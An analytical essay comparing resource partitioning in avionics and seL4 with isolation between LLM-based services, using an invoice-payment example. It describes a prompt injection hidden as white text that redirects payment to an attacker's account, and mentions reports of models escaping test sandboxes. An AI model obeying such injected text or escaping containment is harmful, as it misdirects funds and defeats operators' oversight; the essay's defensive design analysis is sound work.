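# Resource Isolation and Semantic Isolation Between AI Services

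## Aircraft computers, AI services and the question of isolation

Isolation between programs lets one fail without taking others down with it. Engineers usually mean *resource isolation*, in which one program cannot alter another's memory, processor time, devices or credentials (the keys and passwords that open other systems to it) except through channels that the designers declared in advance. Airliners have depended on this since the 1990s. Programs built on language models can have it too, but they also send each other sentences, files and figures, which can be wrong even when all the underlying hardware and software works perfectly. With *semantic isolation*, a service would not fail because a message it received was false, manipulative or misread, even though it kept exchanging messages with the service that sent it. Engineers know how to enforce resource isolation, but it is much less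 clear whether anyone can enforce semantic isolation.

### From separate computers to shared ones

Airliners used to carry a separate computer system for each function, such as the autopilot, the autothrottle (which sets engine thrust), flight management and the cockpit displays. Engineers call this a federated architecture. In *Partitioning in Avionics Architectures*, a study for NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration, Rushby (1999) wrote that the great advantage of a federated architecture is that it inherently contains faults. The functions share very little, so a fault in one function's computer or software is unlikely to reach another. They do exchange data, but designers can build each function to detect and tolerate a faulty or erratic source.

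Giving each function its own computer takes a great deal of hardware. Critical functions have to survive the failure of a processor, so each needs several copies of its machine. Rushby puts the number at four or more for primary flight control, three for the autopilot and two for flight management. The major functions of a large transport aircraft could use as many as 50 processors, which all had to be bought, powered, cooled and maintained. One faulty processor could still ground the aircraft, because one function could not use another's spare.

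Separation also caused a less obvious problem. The autothrottle controls thrust and the autopilot controls pitch, but in flight a change in either affects the other, and no higher function coordinated the two. Rushby quotes an engineer's complaint that the autothrottle constantly upset the autopilot's control of the flight path, and the autopilot upset the autothrottle in turn, so much that the ride became unacceptable in turbulence. The computers disturbed each other through the aircraft they were both controlling, without either corrupting the other, so no barrier between them would have helped.

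Integrated modular avionics, which has largely replaced the federated design, runs several functions on one shared computer system. The Boeing 777 was an early success. Its information management system combined the processing for ten aircraft systems and was the first of its kind in air transport, according to Aviation Today's *Boeing Integrated Avionics Takes Another Step Forward* (2003). The 787's common core hosts up to 80 functions and eliminated more than 100 separate units, the programme's chief systems engineer said in Aviation Today's *Boeing 787 Integration's Next Step* (2005). Boeing said this saved 2,000 pounds of avionics compared with earlier aircraft of the type, according to Aviation Today's *Integrated Modular Avionics Less Is More* (2007). Lukić, Ahlbrecht and colleagues call the integrated design the industry standard in *State-of-the-Art Technologies for Integrated Modular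 Avionics and the Way Ahead* (2023).

Functions that share a computer lose the fault containment that separate computers provide automatically. A faulty function might monopolise the processor, overwrite other functions' memory or send commands to their actuators. Rushby thought it almost impossible for the other functions to protect themselves, because the fault affects the computer they run on. He gives the example of the Phobos I spacecraft, which was lost after a buffer holding keyboard input overflowed into the memory of a critical flight control function.

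Isolation also saves money. Certification authorities require more evidence of correctness when a failure could do more harm. If a trivial function can cause a vital one to fail, the developer must test the trivial function to the vital one's standard, which cancels much of the saving from shared hardware.

Aircraft computers therefore use *partitions*. Each partition is a protected share of a computer's memory, processor time and devices, given to one function. A small trusted program, the *partitioning kernel*, enforces the partitions and the declared channels between them. This is meant to prevent a failure in one partition from causing a failure in another. ARINC 653, a standard that the aviation industry first published in 1997, defines the interface between the partitioning operating system and the applications in the partitions.

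Partitions do not protect against every failure. Krodel and Romanski (2007), in *Real-Time Operating Systems and Component Integration Considerations in Integrated Modular Avionics Systems*, a report for the Federal Aviation Administration, imagine two communication systems that can replace each other in an emergency. If both run on one shared platform and it fails, the pilot loses both. Functions in separate partitions also usually depend on each other for data, such as the airspeed, which they exchange over channels that the system's integrator has configured. If the airspeed arrives intact and on time but is wrong, the partitioning has not failed, and the receiving function has to handle the error, as it did in federated aircraft.

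### From one general agent to many services

Avionics engineers moved from many separate computers to one shared computer, while some AI theory went the other way, dividing one all-purpose system into parts. Drexler (2019) argued against picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent with its own goals in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a book-length report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He noted that people already used AI as services such as translation, speech recognition and search, and that many more were built into other services. A complex service could combine specialised ones, some of which only coordinate the rest. His favourite example was translation, in which a system takes in text, outputs text and stops. The system may need very broad knowledge of the world to translate well, but it doesn't need any plans for the world.

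Drexler borrowed from ordinary software engineering, where programmers divide a system into modules and let each module rely on what another does without knowing how. He argued that restricting resources and information at boundaries constrains what a system can do. He also devoted a chapter to the "ample risks" of this arrangement, which include helping bad actors and making dangerous agents easier to build. His main concern, though, was what a powerful system might choose to do. Bounded tasks address that concern well, but they address less well the problem of what one bounded service might communicate to another.

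Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although the technology was very different from what he had anticipated. That technology was the large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text that produces new text in reply to the text it receives. Services built on such a model can be only slightly specialised. Two services may use the same general model with different instructions and permissions.

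From here on, an *AI service* means a language model together with its instructions, context, tools and permissions, set up to do one kind of task for people or other services. Many writers call something similar an "agent". *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, reserves that word for a model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through a tool, observing the result and repeating. A service may run such a loop or answer once and stop.

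The *context* is all the text a model receives when it produces its next output: the operator's instructions, earlier messages, documents, and tool results. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines it in terms of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and treats it as a scarce resource because models recall less accurately as the context grows. One remedy is to divide a large job among several models, each with its own context. A subordinate model may process tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of one or two thousand to the coordinating model. This gives a degree of *context isolation*, meaning that text in one model's context does not enter another's unless something explicitly passes it on. Any mistakes in the summary still reach the coordinating model.

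One service may call another through a programming interface, send it a message in plain language, or leave a file where it will find it. Agent2Agent, a protocol that Google published in 2025 for delegating work from one agent to another, allows a message to contain text, raw bytes, a link or structured data (Ghumare, *A2A v1.0*, 2026). Its designers assumed that the receiving agent is opaque, meaning that the sender cannot see its tools, memory, model or plan. The Model Context Protocol, a separate standard for access to tools, allows a tool to return structured or unstructured content. Such protocols define the format of a message and how the receiver can parse it. They do not check whether the content is true, much as a partition in an aircraft computer does not check whether an airspeed is correct.

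Unlike an autopilot, a language model receives its operator's instructions and an outsider's document as one run of text, and no mechanism comparable to memory protection forces it to treat the document purely as material to work on. Developers train models to respect the difference between instructions and documents, with imperfect success. *Manipulation* is content written to make its receiver do something its operator did not ask for. Its main form here is *prompt injection*, in which an attacker places instructions in an email, web page or file that the model will read during its normal work.

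### An invoice for €1,250

Suppose a company receives invoices by email and processes them with three AI services. The reader service opens each email and fills in a short record with the supplier, invoice number, amount, bank account and due date. The planner service takes the record, looks up the matching order and decides what to pay and when. The payment service carries out the planner's decision and is the only one with bank credentials. Each service runs in its own partition, and two declared channels connect them, one from reader to planner and one from planner to payment.

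This is close to current practice. In mid-2026, Reid and colleagues consulted insurers, financial firms, online marketplaces and others about their use of agents, and found firms using tightly limited agents to turn submitted documents into structured information. Elaborate systems of cooperating agents were still rare, and firms that chained agents together usually used a single hand-off from one to the next. The three-way split, which keeps the service that reads strangers' emails from accessing the bank, also follows the old bookkeeping rule that nobody should both initiate and approve a payment.

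Now an invoice arrives for €1,250, made up of €1,000 for goods and €250 of tax at 25 percent. The payment can go wrong in at least four ways.

The reader may misread the figure and report €12,500. The record has all its fields, the figure is a number, and the planner receives the record exactly as the reader sent it. If the planner has nothing to compare the figure with, the company pays €11,250 too much.

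Or the email may contain text addressed to the model. Under the invoice, perhaps in white letters on a white background, an attacker has written that the supplier has changed banks and that any assistant processing this message should enter the account below. The reader enters that account along with the correct amount and supplier name, and €1,250 goes to a stranger. The attacker did not have to break into any partition, because the text came in by the route meant for invoices and the reader passed the account number to the planner like any other.

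The planner can also go wrong when the reader has made no mistake. Say the reader enters the net price, €1,000, under "amount", and the planner treats it as the gross total. The supplier is then €250 short. The figure was correct, but the two services used "amount" differently. Reid and colleagues note that in the hand-offs they saw, the first agent passed on the original context in full, which leaves little room for such misunderstandings. A planner given the whole email could have seen the line for tax, but it would also have received the attacker's white letters, which would make it easier to mislead.

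The last case, a *shared misconception*, is the hardest to notice. Two or more services hold the same false belief because of a common cause. Suppose the goods qualify for a reduced tax rate of 10 percent but the supplier has charged 25 percent by mistake, so the right total is €1,100. The reader and the planner both wrongly assume that 25 percent applies to all goods, perhaps because they run on the same model or because their training data contained the same outdated guidance. The reader marks the tax as correct. As a precaution, the planner recalculates the total from the net price, also gets €1,250, and approves it. The company loses €150, and its records show that two services checked the total.

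These are all *semantic errors*, faults in the content of a correctly delivered, well-formed message or in the receiver's reading of it. The partitioning kernel would detect nothing wrong in any of the four cases, because no service wrote to another's memory or took another's processor time, and every message arrived unchanged through a declared channel. The partitions did usefully keep the bank credentials away from the reader, so the attacker had to work through the planner instead of paying himself directly, but the money was still misdirected. Partitions by themselves stop none of the four errors, which raises the question of whether any enforced boundary can.

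## Resource isolation: what a partition guarantees

In 1999 Rushby defined what a partition should guarantee by comparing the shared aircraft computer with the separate computers it replaced. Under his "Gold Standard", a partitioned system must contain faults as effectively as an idealised system in which every partition has its own processor and peripherals, and dedicated lines carry all communication between partitions. Partitioning has to protect functions only from the danger that sharing adds, which is that a design or programming fault in one function disturbs another. It does not have to protect them from a breakdown of the processor itself.

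This is a good benchmark for people who design or certify partitions, but it is less useful to the programmers who write the functions, because they can't test software on a hypothetical computer. Rushby therefore added an Alternative Gold Standard, under which the behaviour and performance of software in one partition "must be unaffected by the software in other partitions". A programmer can then test an autopilot on the real system while the other partitions are empty or hold simple stand-ins that supply data. The autopilot should run exactly the same way once those partitions hold the real software, even if that software is faulty.

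Rushby defined two requirements for partitioning. *Spatial partitioning* means that software in one partition cannot change another partition's software or private data, in memory or in transit, or command its private devices or actuators. *Temporal partitioning* means that software in one partition cannot affect the service that another receives from shared resources such as the processor. That service includes how well the resource performs and how often, how promptly, how regularly and for how long the partition can use it. If the three invoice services shared a computer, spatial partitioning would stop the reader from overwriting the planner's list of orders, and temporal partitioning would stop the reader from delaying a payment by taking too much processor time.

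### How a kernel keeps partitions apart

A processor has at least two modes. Applications run in user mode, where hardware called the memory management unit checks or translates every memory address they use, following tables that only the kernel can change. The kernel fills in these tables so that no two partitions can reach the same memory, except for any locations the designers set aside for communication. It protects its own memory in the same way. On most modern processors, software operates a device by reading and writing particular memory addresses, so the same tables can keep one partition away from another's devices. However, some devices write to memory without going through the memory management unit. A partition that controls such a device could use it to overwrite other partitions' memory, unless extra hardware limits the addresses the device can reach.

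The kernel also has to save and restore the registers, the small stores inside the processor that hold the values it is working on. When the kernel switches partitions, it copies the registers to memory that belongs to the suspended partition and loads the values it saved earlier for the next one. The next partition's software resumes where it left off, and the only sign that anything else has used the processor is the time that has passed. In some systems, each partition instead finishes its work within its time slice and starts from a known state the next time, which avoids most of the copying.

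The kernel divides processor time by setting a timer before it hands over the processor and taking the processor back when the timer runs out, even from a program stuck in a loop. The simplest schedule is fixed in advance and gives a partition, say, 20 milliseconds in every 100. But other partitions can still be blocked if the overrunning partition holds a device they need. Rushby concluded that partitions should not share devices directly. A separate partition should own each shared device and handle requests for it.

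Fixed schedules also restrict how partitions communicate. One partition cannot call another and wait for the reply, because a faulty partition might never reply. It has to leave a request in the other's buffer, continue its own work, and check for a reply in a later time slice. Rushby thought a fixed quota of requests was also necessary, since a faulty partition could otherwise overload another with them.

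Each pair of communicating partitions needs its own buffer. If two senders shared one, either could overwrite the other's data. But a private buffer does not make its contents more reliable. Rushby wrote that when sender and receiver share the buffer's memory, the receiver must assume that the sender can write anything there whenever the sender is running. He mentions the Clementine spacecraft. A software fault sent garbage over an unguarded data bus, a device on the bus interpreted it as a command to fire all the thrusters without limit, and the spacecraft was lost.

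### Noninterference

In computer security, the precise version of "unaffected" is *noninterference*, which Goguen and Meseguer introduced in 1982. Roughly, one component does not interfere with another if changing or removing the first component's inputs changes nothing that the second can observe.

Take two components, A and B. Let *h* be any history of inputs to the whole system, and let *h* − A be the same history with all of A's inputs deleted. Write out(*h*, *b*) for the output that B receives if it submits the input *b* after the history *h*. A does not interfere with B if, for every history *h* and every input *b* from B,

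out(*h*, *b*) = out(*h* − A, *b*).

Suppose that A and B keep separate files and neither can open the other's, but the system does not allow two files to have the same name. A creates a file called "invoice-17", and then B tries to use the same name and gets an error. If we delete A's input, B's attempt succeeds. B's output depends on A's input, so A interferes with B, even though A never touched B's data. A could use this to send B a secret message by creating or not creating files whose names they had agreed on. Security researchers call this a covert channel, a route for information that nobody designed as one. Giving each component its own set of names removes this channel, provided that a faulty A cannot create files under B's names.

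Nobody can check every possible history one at a time, so a proof usually works with single steps. Say that two states of the system "look the same to B" if B's view of them is identical. Noninterference then follows from three conditions:

- If two states look the same to B, an input from B produces the same output in both.
- If two states look the same to B, they still do after the same input, whoever submits it.
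- An input from A leaves the state looking the same to B as before.

This follows from comparing the full history with the one that omits A's inputs. Both start in the same state. A's inputs occur only in the full history and don't change how it looks to B. Every other input occurs in both histories and keeps them looking the same to B. B's input at the end therefore produces the same output in both. The file names break the third condition because A changes a list that B can test.

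### The exception for intended communication

Strict noninterference is useless for the reader and the planner, because the company connected them so that the reader would affect the planner. If we delete the emails that the reader receives, the planner should have nothing to pay.

Rushby recognized that his Alternative Gold Standard had a problem, because software in separate partitions is seldom completely independent. He wrote that "unaffected" needs to be qualified in some way that allows only the effects of intended communication, and he thought the standard needed further development before it could apply to interacting partitions. His original Gold Standard allows communication through dedicated lines but sets no condition on what they carry, so a system that delivers a wrong airspeed intact still meets that standard.

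Noninterference also has a qualified version, called *intransitive*, in which designers specify which components may directly influence which others. Rushby's example is a device that encrypts messages before they go out on a network. The body of each message passes through an encryption unit, but the header has to stay readable, so it goes through a bypass. The policy allows information to get from the unencrypted side to the network side only through these two components. Rushby noted that what they must do with the information is a separate problem.

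The reader and planner fit this pattern if we treat the buffer between them as a third component. The reader may influence the buffer, and the buffer may influence the planner, but the reader may not influence the planner directly. Rushby found the extra component "artificial and unattractive", though it distinguishes using the message channel from tampering with the planner's memory. The difficulty for semantic isolation is that "intended" describes the channel, not the message. A policy that permits the channel also permits every effect that a message sent through it may have, including the effects of a false message.

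### What the seL4 proof covers

Guarantees of this kind can be very strong. seL4 is a microkernel, an operating-system core with only a few basic mechanisms. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved in *seL4* that it enforces a form of intransitive noninterference. Their proof covers the kernel's 8,830 lines of C code, and a computer checked every step. They assumed that once the system has started, every program outside the kernel is malicious and they all work together.

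The theorem concerns two possible states of the system that agree on a given partition's contents, on the scheduler, and on the contents of every partition that the policy allows to send it information during the next *n* steps. After *n* steps, the given partition's contents must still be the same in both, however else the two states differed at the start. Nothing outside the permitted sources can therefore have influenced it.

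One of their examples resembles the link from reader to planner. Partition 2 may read one page of Partition 1's memory, and Partition 1 may send Partition 2 notifications, so information should flow only from 1 to 2. When Partition 1 sends a notification, the kernel has to check the state of the channel, including whether a receiver is waiting at the other end. Murray and colleagues had to prove that sending looks the same to the sender whatever that state is, which was among the hardest parts of the work. The proof also revealed a way for information to leak that people who had worked on seL4 for years had not considered. The kernel deletes an object when the last reference to it disappears, so a partition that deleted its own reference might detect whether another partition still held one. The team therefore required the system to keep a spare copy of every such reference where no partition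 can reach it.

The proof took about 51 person-months, in addition to the roughly 25 person-years spent on an earlier proof that the C code does what its specification describes. The later proof assumes that the compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and about 450 lines of assembly code are correct, and that the system is configured properly. It applies to a single processor where devices cannot write to memory directly and only the timer may interrupt a running program.

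It also leaves out channels that depend on precise timing. Partitions that share a cache, the fast memory that holds recently used data, can affect each other's speed. A partition can also overrun its time slice slightly by making a request to the kernel just before the slice ends. Murray and colleagues knew of both problems and listed remedies, but these reduce performance, and they left the choice to whoever deploys the system.

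Even without these gaps, the theorem would hold whether the reader reported €1,250 or €12,500, because it limits what can influence the planner, and the reader is allowed to.

### Sandboxes and credentials for AI services

Few companies run AI services on a kernel like seL4. Containers are a common choice. A container packages a program with the files it needs and gives it a restricted view of the machine. Containers on one machine share its operating-system kernel, so a single flaw in that kernel may let a program escape. Podala Narasimha (2026), in *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, recommends stronger barriers for agents that run code they wrote. One is gVisor, which handles the program's requests in a second kernel that sits between the program and the machine's own kernel. This slows the program somewhat. Another is Kata Containers, which runs each group of containers in a small virtual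 machine with its own kernel.

Credentials need separating as well. In Podala Narasimha's design, each agent has its own identity and short-lived credentials, and the sandbox where it runs generated code has none. When an agent acts for a user, it should also present that user's authority, so that nobody can use the agent to do something they could not do themselves. Network rules block all traffic by default and allow only a few named routes. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker already controls everything the agent does, and considers what the agent could still reach. He argues for the architecture but does not measure how many attacks it would stop.

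In the invoice system, the reader could run in a small virtual machine with a fixed share of processor time and memory, and with network routes only to its language model and the planner's inbox. With these limits, an attacker who took complete control of the reader could not change the order database or slow down the payment service, but could still send the planner any record.

The language model is harder to partition. Podala Narasimha treats the model provider as a service that the agents reach over the network, outside the company's trusted systems. If the reader and the planner share an account with that provider, a flood of junk email to the reader could use up the account's allowance and leave the planner unable to run. Temporal partitioning would then have failed, even though each service has its own virtual machine. Giving each service its own allowance would prevent this.

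AI services also need stricter isolation than aircraft functions in one respect. Rushby thought that secret messages through covert channels mattered little in aircraft, because the sender and receiver would have to collude, and a fault wouldn't make them do that. He would even let two functions share scratch memory without clearing it, if each started afresh every time and its makers had verified that it worked whatever the other had left there. But an attacker who can get text to two AI services might instruct both to collude, and nobody can verify that a language model will ignore text in a leftover file. Podala Narasimha therefore recommends a new sandbox for each session, so that nothing from one user's session carries over to the next.

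Resource isolation also fails in practice. In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had got out of an environment meant to isolate them, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had reached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

### Separate machines, shared contexts

A well-sandboxed service can still mix everything it reads in one context. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with operating systems part by part. The language model corresponds to an untrusted user, the program that runs the agent to the kernel, the tools to the requests that programs make to the kernel, and the context to memory.

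When a user runs several programs from one script, the operating system gives each its own memory, and the programs pass on results only through explicit channels such as files. Pirch and colleagues examined four open-source agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw) and found no equivalent in any of them. Results from successive tool calls stay in the same context, where one tool's output can influence how the agent uses the next. The agent sometimes summarises its context when it runs out of room, which incidentally separates the results a little, but none of the four had a deliberate isolation policy.

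NemoClaw runs the whole agent inside a sandbox and filters its network traffic more thoroughly than the others do, but its tools still share a context. So a system can have strong resource isolation without context isolation.

These are general-purpose assistants that run on a user's own machine and can install extensions written by strangers, so the finding does not carry over directly to tightly limited services. The invoice system already has a separate context for each of its three services, but the problem can recur inside a single service. If the reader works through a morning's emails in one long context, the white text in one supplier's invoice is still in that context when the model reads the next supplier's, and may change the account number it reports for a legitimate invoice. Starting a new context for each email would prevent that.

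Pirch and colleagues propose something similar for tools, where each call would get a context with only the data it needs and explicit channels for input and output. They argue this is feasible but did not see it in any of the agents they studied. A context has no internal equivalent of memory protection, so the separation has to happen before the model receives the text.

Some researchers now use "isolation" for more than the separation of memory or contexts. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sorts research on agent safety by five boundaries: between user and agent, agent and tool, agent and execution (where a decision becomes an action), one agent and another, and the system and its environment. It classifies each failure by the boundary where isolation first broke down, since a failure often spreads across other boundaries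 afterwards. In this scheme, the white text in the invoice first crosses the boundary between the environment and the system, when the reader treats a stranger's words as an instruction. It then passes from one agent to another as an account number.

Jing and colleagues want each message between agents to remain "a bounded contribution rather than an unverified control signal". This is a much stronger requirement than Rushby's standards, because it covers what the receiver does with a message after it arrives. In the invoice system, the account number is a contribution if the planner checks it against the supplier's file before paying, and a control signal if the planner pays without checking.

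## Semantic errors: how a well-formed message can be wrong

A semantic error is an error in a message's content or in the receiver's understanding of it. The planner receives the attacker's account number intact, on time and in the right field, but it is the wrong account. This is a semantic error even if the planner notices it and pays nobody.

A message has a semantic error if it arrives intact, on time and in the right format, but its content is false, misleading or misunderstood. A message is corrupted if it differs from the one the sender sent, and late if it arrives after the receiver needed it. It has the wrong format if it breaks the structure that the receiver's software expects. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists malformed data sent between agents among the problems that developers report.

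Some of these faults are much easier to notice than others. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) disturbed messages between AI agents working on 100 tasks and recorded how often a run failed silently, with no immediate sign of trouble. Among the failures they could fully trace, none was silent when the final hand-off of evidence never arrived or missed its deadline. The silent share was 26.3 percent when they altered a message's meaning on the way, and 76.2 percent when they removed part of the content and left the rest readable.

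The messages that Zhou and colleagues altered are corrupted in the sense used here, because the sender had sent something else. Comparing them with the originals would expose the changes. If the reader itself writes €12,500 by mistake, the copy that arrives matches the original, so the comparison would not reveal the error. Zhou and colleagues excluded errors in an agent's own reasoning from their study, so their figures don't show how often people or programs miss such errors.

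### Weaver's three levels

The distinction between delivery and meaning is older than AI services. Weaver (1949), in *Recent Contributions to The Mathematical Theory of Communication*, explained Claude Shannon's new theory of communication to a wider audience and divided the problems of communication into three levels:

- Level A, the technical problem: how accurately can the symbols be transmitted?
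- Level B, the semantic problem: how precisely do the symbols convey the desired meaning?
- Level C, the effectiveness problem: how effectively does the received meaning affect conduct in the desired way?

Shannon's theory applies primarily to Level A. It measures information by the range of messages a sender could have chosen, so a meaningful message and a nonsensical one can carry the same amount. Weaver compared the theory to a discreet telegraph clerk who accepts every telegram and pays no attention to whether the news is sad, joyous or embarrassing. A partitioning kernel similarly carries messages without regard to their meaning.

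Weaver judged Level B by comparing the receiver's interpretation with what the sender meant. The net price that the planner took for a gross total fails this test, but the misread figure passes because the reader meant €12,500 and the planner understood €12,500. Whether the message is true doesn't affect the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* starts from a general definition that also leaves out truth, requiring only well-formed and meaningful data. Floridi (2005), in *Is Semantic Information Meaningful Data?*, argued that this definition is too weak and that false content is not semantic information at all. Whichever definition is right, an engineer needs to test a message against both the sender's meaning and the facts.

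Level C has a different gap, because it doesn't specify whose desires count. If the sender's do, a successful prompt injection is fully successful communication, because the text arrives exactly and the model interprets it as the attacker meant and does what the attacker wanted. It is an error only if we judge the result by what the receiver's operator wanted. Weaver did note that "success" and "desired" depend on value judgments, and that his levels overlap.

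### Four kinds of semantic error

The four failures of the €1,250 invoice differ in where the fault lies and in what evidence would reveal it.

| Kind | In the invoice system | Where the fault lies | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim | The reader reports €12,500 | The sender | The original invoice, or the matching order |
| Manipulation | White text gives the reader a stranger's account | The message, which an attacker wrote to misdirect its receiver | The account already in the supplier's file, or a call to a known number |
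| Mismatch of meaning | The reader enters a net price and the planner treats it as gross | The receiver's reading, or the lack of an agreed definition | Each service's definition of "amount", or a test invoice with a known total |
| Shared misconception | Both services apply 25 percent tax to goods taxed at 10 percent | A common cause, such as the same training data | A source that does not depend on that cause, such as the tax authority's current rates |

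These kinds of error can follow one another in a single incident. The white text manipulates the reader. By the time the account number reaches the planner, it is only a false claim in an ordinary field, so a program that searched the planner's input for hidden instructions would find none.

Manipulation also does not have to contain anything false. "Pay this invoice before all the others" is an instruction, so checking the email's facts would not catch it. It is manipulation because the operator never gave the sender authority over the order of payments.

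Asking the receiver whether it understood is an unreliable way to resolve a mismatch of meaning. Weaver imagined Mr. Y asking Mr. X "Do you now understand me?" and getting the answer "Certainly, I do", though Mr. X may not have understood the question. A planner would probably also confirm that it knows what "amount" means, even if it uses the word differently. Weaver thought that explanations could make the problem tolerable, but never remove it, if they used words whose meaning people had already established in practice. Paying a test invoice establishes the meaning of "amount" in practice, because the payment shows which meaning the planner used.

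Comparing the two services' answers cannot reveal a misconception they share. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that teams built from one model communicated more smoothly than mixed teams but had more trouble recovering from errors. They suspected that the agents in the single-model teams shared blind spots.

### A number in the wrong unit

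NASA launched the Mars Climate Orbiter in December 1998 and lost it the following September. Its thrusters fired regularly to slow the flywheels that controlled its orientation, and each firing changed its course a little. Software on the ground calculated the impulse of each firing, which is force multiplied by time, and wrote it to a file for the navigators. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traced the loss to this file, because the software wrote the impulse in pound-seconds when the specification required newton-seconds.

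One pound of force is about 4.45 newtons. A firing of 4.45 newton-seconds therefore appeared in the file as 1, which the navigation software treated as 1 newton-second, so it underestimated the effect of each firing by a factor of 4.45. The navigators had aimed for the craft to pass 226 kilometres above Mars at the closest point of its first orbit. Calculations after the loss put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, below the minimum of 80 it needed to survive.

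The file also had format errors at first, which kept the navigators from using it for the first four months while engineers fixed them. In April 1999 the navigators started using the correctly formatted file, which still had the wrong units. Within a week they could see that its figures underestimated the firings, but they didn't find out why. Their own measurements were little help, because they could directly observe only motion along the line from Earth to the craft, and most of the thrust was at right angles to that line. The craft's onboard software used the right units and sent its own figures for the changes in velocity to Earth, but the navigation team learned of these only long after launch. The board thought that comparing the two sets of figures early might have uncovered the problem.

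It is less obvious which kind of semantic error this was. The specification had already set the unit, so the numbers were false under the agreed meaning and the sender was at fault. In NASA JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, an early statement from the laboratory that navigated the craft, reviewers reported only that one team had used English units and the other metric, which suggests a mismatch of meaning for which both teams were equally responsible. The same file would have been a mismatch if nobody had specified a unit.

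The case also shows that a stricter format can turn some semantic errors into format errors. If the format had required a unit beside every number, and the software had labelled its output correctly, a simple program could have rejected the file on arrival.

### True, out of date, or right by luck

A true statement can also be a semantic error. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026), a classification of deception by language models, distinguishes fabrication and omission from "pragmatic distortion", in which a technically true statement misleads through its framing, emphasis or implications. The category includes summaries that mislead unintentionally. Suppose the reader tells the planner that the supplier's last eleven invoices all named the same account, but leaves out that today's invoice names another. The planner may conclude from this accurate statement that it has nothing to check.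 A service that only compiles payment histories could use the same statement safely. The definition of a semantic error therefore has to include the receiver's understanding.

A report can also go out of date. The reader correctly reports the supplier's account on Monday and the message arrives on time, but the supplier closes the account on Wednesday and the planner uses the report on Friday. If the report gave its date, it is still true of Monday, and the planner is wrong to apply it to Friday. If it gave no date, the planner had no way to see how old the claim was. Zhou and colleagues tested a similar-looking delivery fault, in which an old message is redelivered in place of a current one. Numbering the messages would expose that fault, but it would not reveal that an account had closed.

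The opposite case is a correct answer from a bad source. Suppose the scan of an invoice is illegible, so the reader guesses €1,250 because that was last month's bill, and happens to be right. The planner receives a true figure, understands it and pays the correct amount. The figure contains no semantic error, although a reader that guesses will eventually send a false one. If the reader adds "as stated on the invoice", that part of the message is false, and the planner may skip a check because of it.

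Some evaluators are stricter and also check the evidence behind an answer. Zhou and colleagues counted one run as a failure even though its final answer matched the expected one, because the message supporting the answer had lost three required pieces of evidence. That makes sense if the system has to justify its answers. In the terms used here, the answer was right but its support was missing, and it helps to judge the two separately.

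### Semantic laundering

A lucky guess does more damage once other services treat it as established. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *Semantic Laundering in AI Agent Architectures*, argue that common designs routinely let services make this mistake. They call a claim well supported, or "warranted", when a chain of admissible inferences connects it to observations. A processing step strengthens a claim only if it adds a new observation or a new, validated rule of inference. *Semantic laundering* occurs when a weakly supported claim gains a stronger status by passing through a trusted interface, without any such step.

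Suppose the planner calls a tool named "supplier verification" to check the new bank account. The tool is a second language model, which reads the same email and returns "verified". The planner's software stores this as a tool result, just as it stores results from the order database. The payment now appears verified, even though the check added no new evidence about who owns the account.

Romanchuk and Bondar connect this with a puzzle that the philosopher Edmund Gettier raised in 1963, about beliefs that are true and apparently justified but correct only by luck. They distinguish laundering from hallucination, since a laundered claim may be true, and from prompt injection, since it needs no attacker. They also offer a theorem, which they call Inevitable Self-Licensing. It makes three assumptions:

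- The system treats statements from the agent and statements from its tools as the same type of thing.
- It accepts every tool result as an observation, whatever kind of tool produced it.
- It gives each statement a status, such as fit to assert or not, and statements from language models can influence that status.

An agent produces a statement *p*₁, and a tool passes it to a second model, which replies with *p*₂. The system accepts *p*₂ as an observation and uses it to decide the status of *p*₁. But *p*₂ is also just a language model's statement, so the system is using one such statement to justify another. Romanchuk and Bondar conclude that this circular justification is unavoidable in any system of this type and that better models can't remove it. They propose classifying tools as observers (sensors and database queries), computations, or generators (language models), and never counting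 a generator's output as an observation.

Romanchuk and Bondar assume that every tool result counts as an observation, but they accept that this is a design choice and that designers could choose otherwise. They support the assumption with examples of typical code, not a survey. Storing a reply under the heading "tool" also doesn't determine how much a model will rely on it, which has to be measured.

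*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) gave twelve models sets of web pages that all repeated one weak source, such as an anonymous forum guess about when a fictional town was founded. Seven models presented the claim as established in 29 to 96 percent of 100 scenarios. The other five did so in 0 to 5 percent, while still accepting most claims that had independent sources. So model quality matters, at least for this form of laundering. But the good results depended partly on surface cues. When every page had the same neutral style and only the citations revealed the common source, Claude Sonnet accepted 53 of 100 such claims and Claude Haiku accepted 68.

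The same experiments support explicit labels. GPT-4o recognised the weak source in 97 of 100 cases when asked directly. When the next step received only GPT-4o's written summary, it called the claim established in 76 of 100 answers. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict as a separate label reduced that to 3. But the label has to be right. In runs with a deliberately poor labeller, the models that received a wrong label called the weak claim established in 159 of 164 cases.

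I find the word "circular" the weakest part of the theorem's conclusion.

One statement can affect another's status without the two depending on each other, as when a colleague checks a calculation. The theorem also requires the premise that a language model's output can never be evidence, which Romanchuk and Bondar extend even to an ideal model. Most philosophers who study testimony, or learning from what others say, would reject such a rule for human speakers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs independent reasons to think a speaker reliable, while non-reductionists require only the absence of reasons for doubt. Even on the stricter, reductionist view, a record of 10,000 invoices that people had checked against the reader's output would be a reason to trust its next figure. That record also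 consists of observations, so it arguably satisfies Romanchuk and Bondar's definition of warrant.

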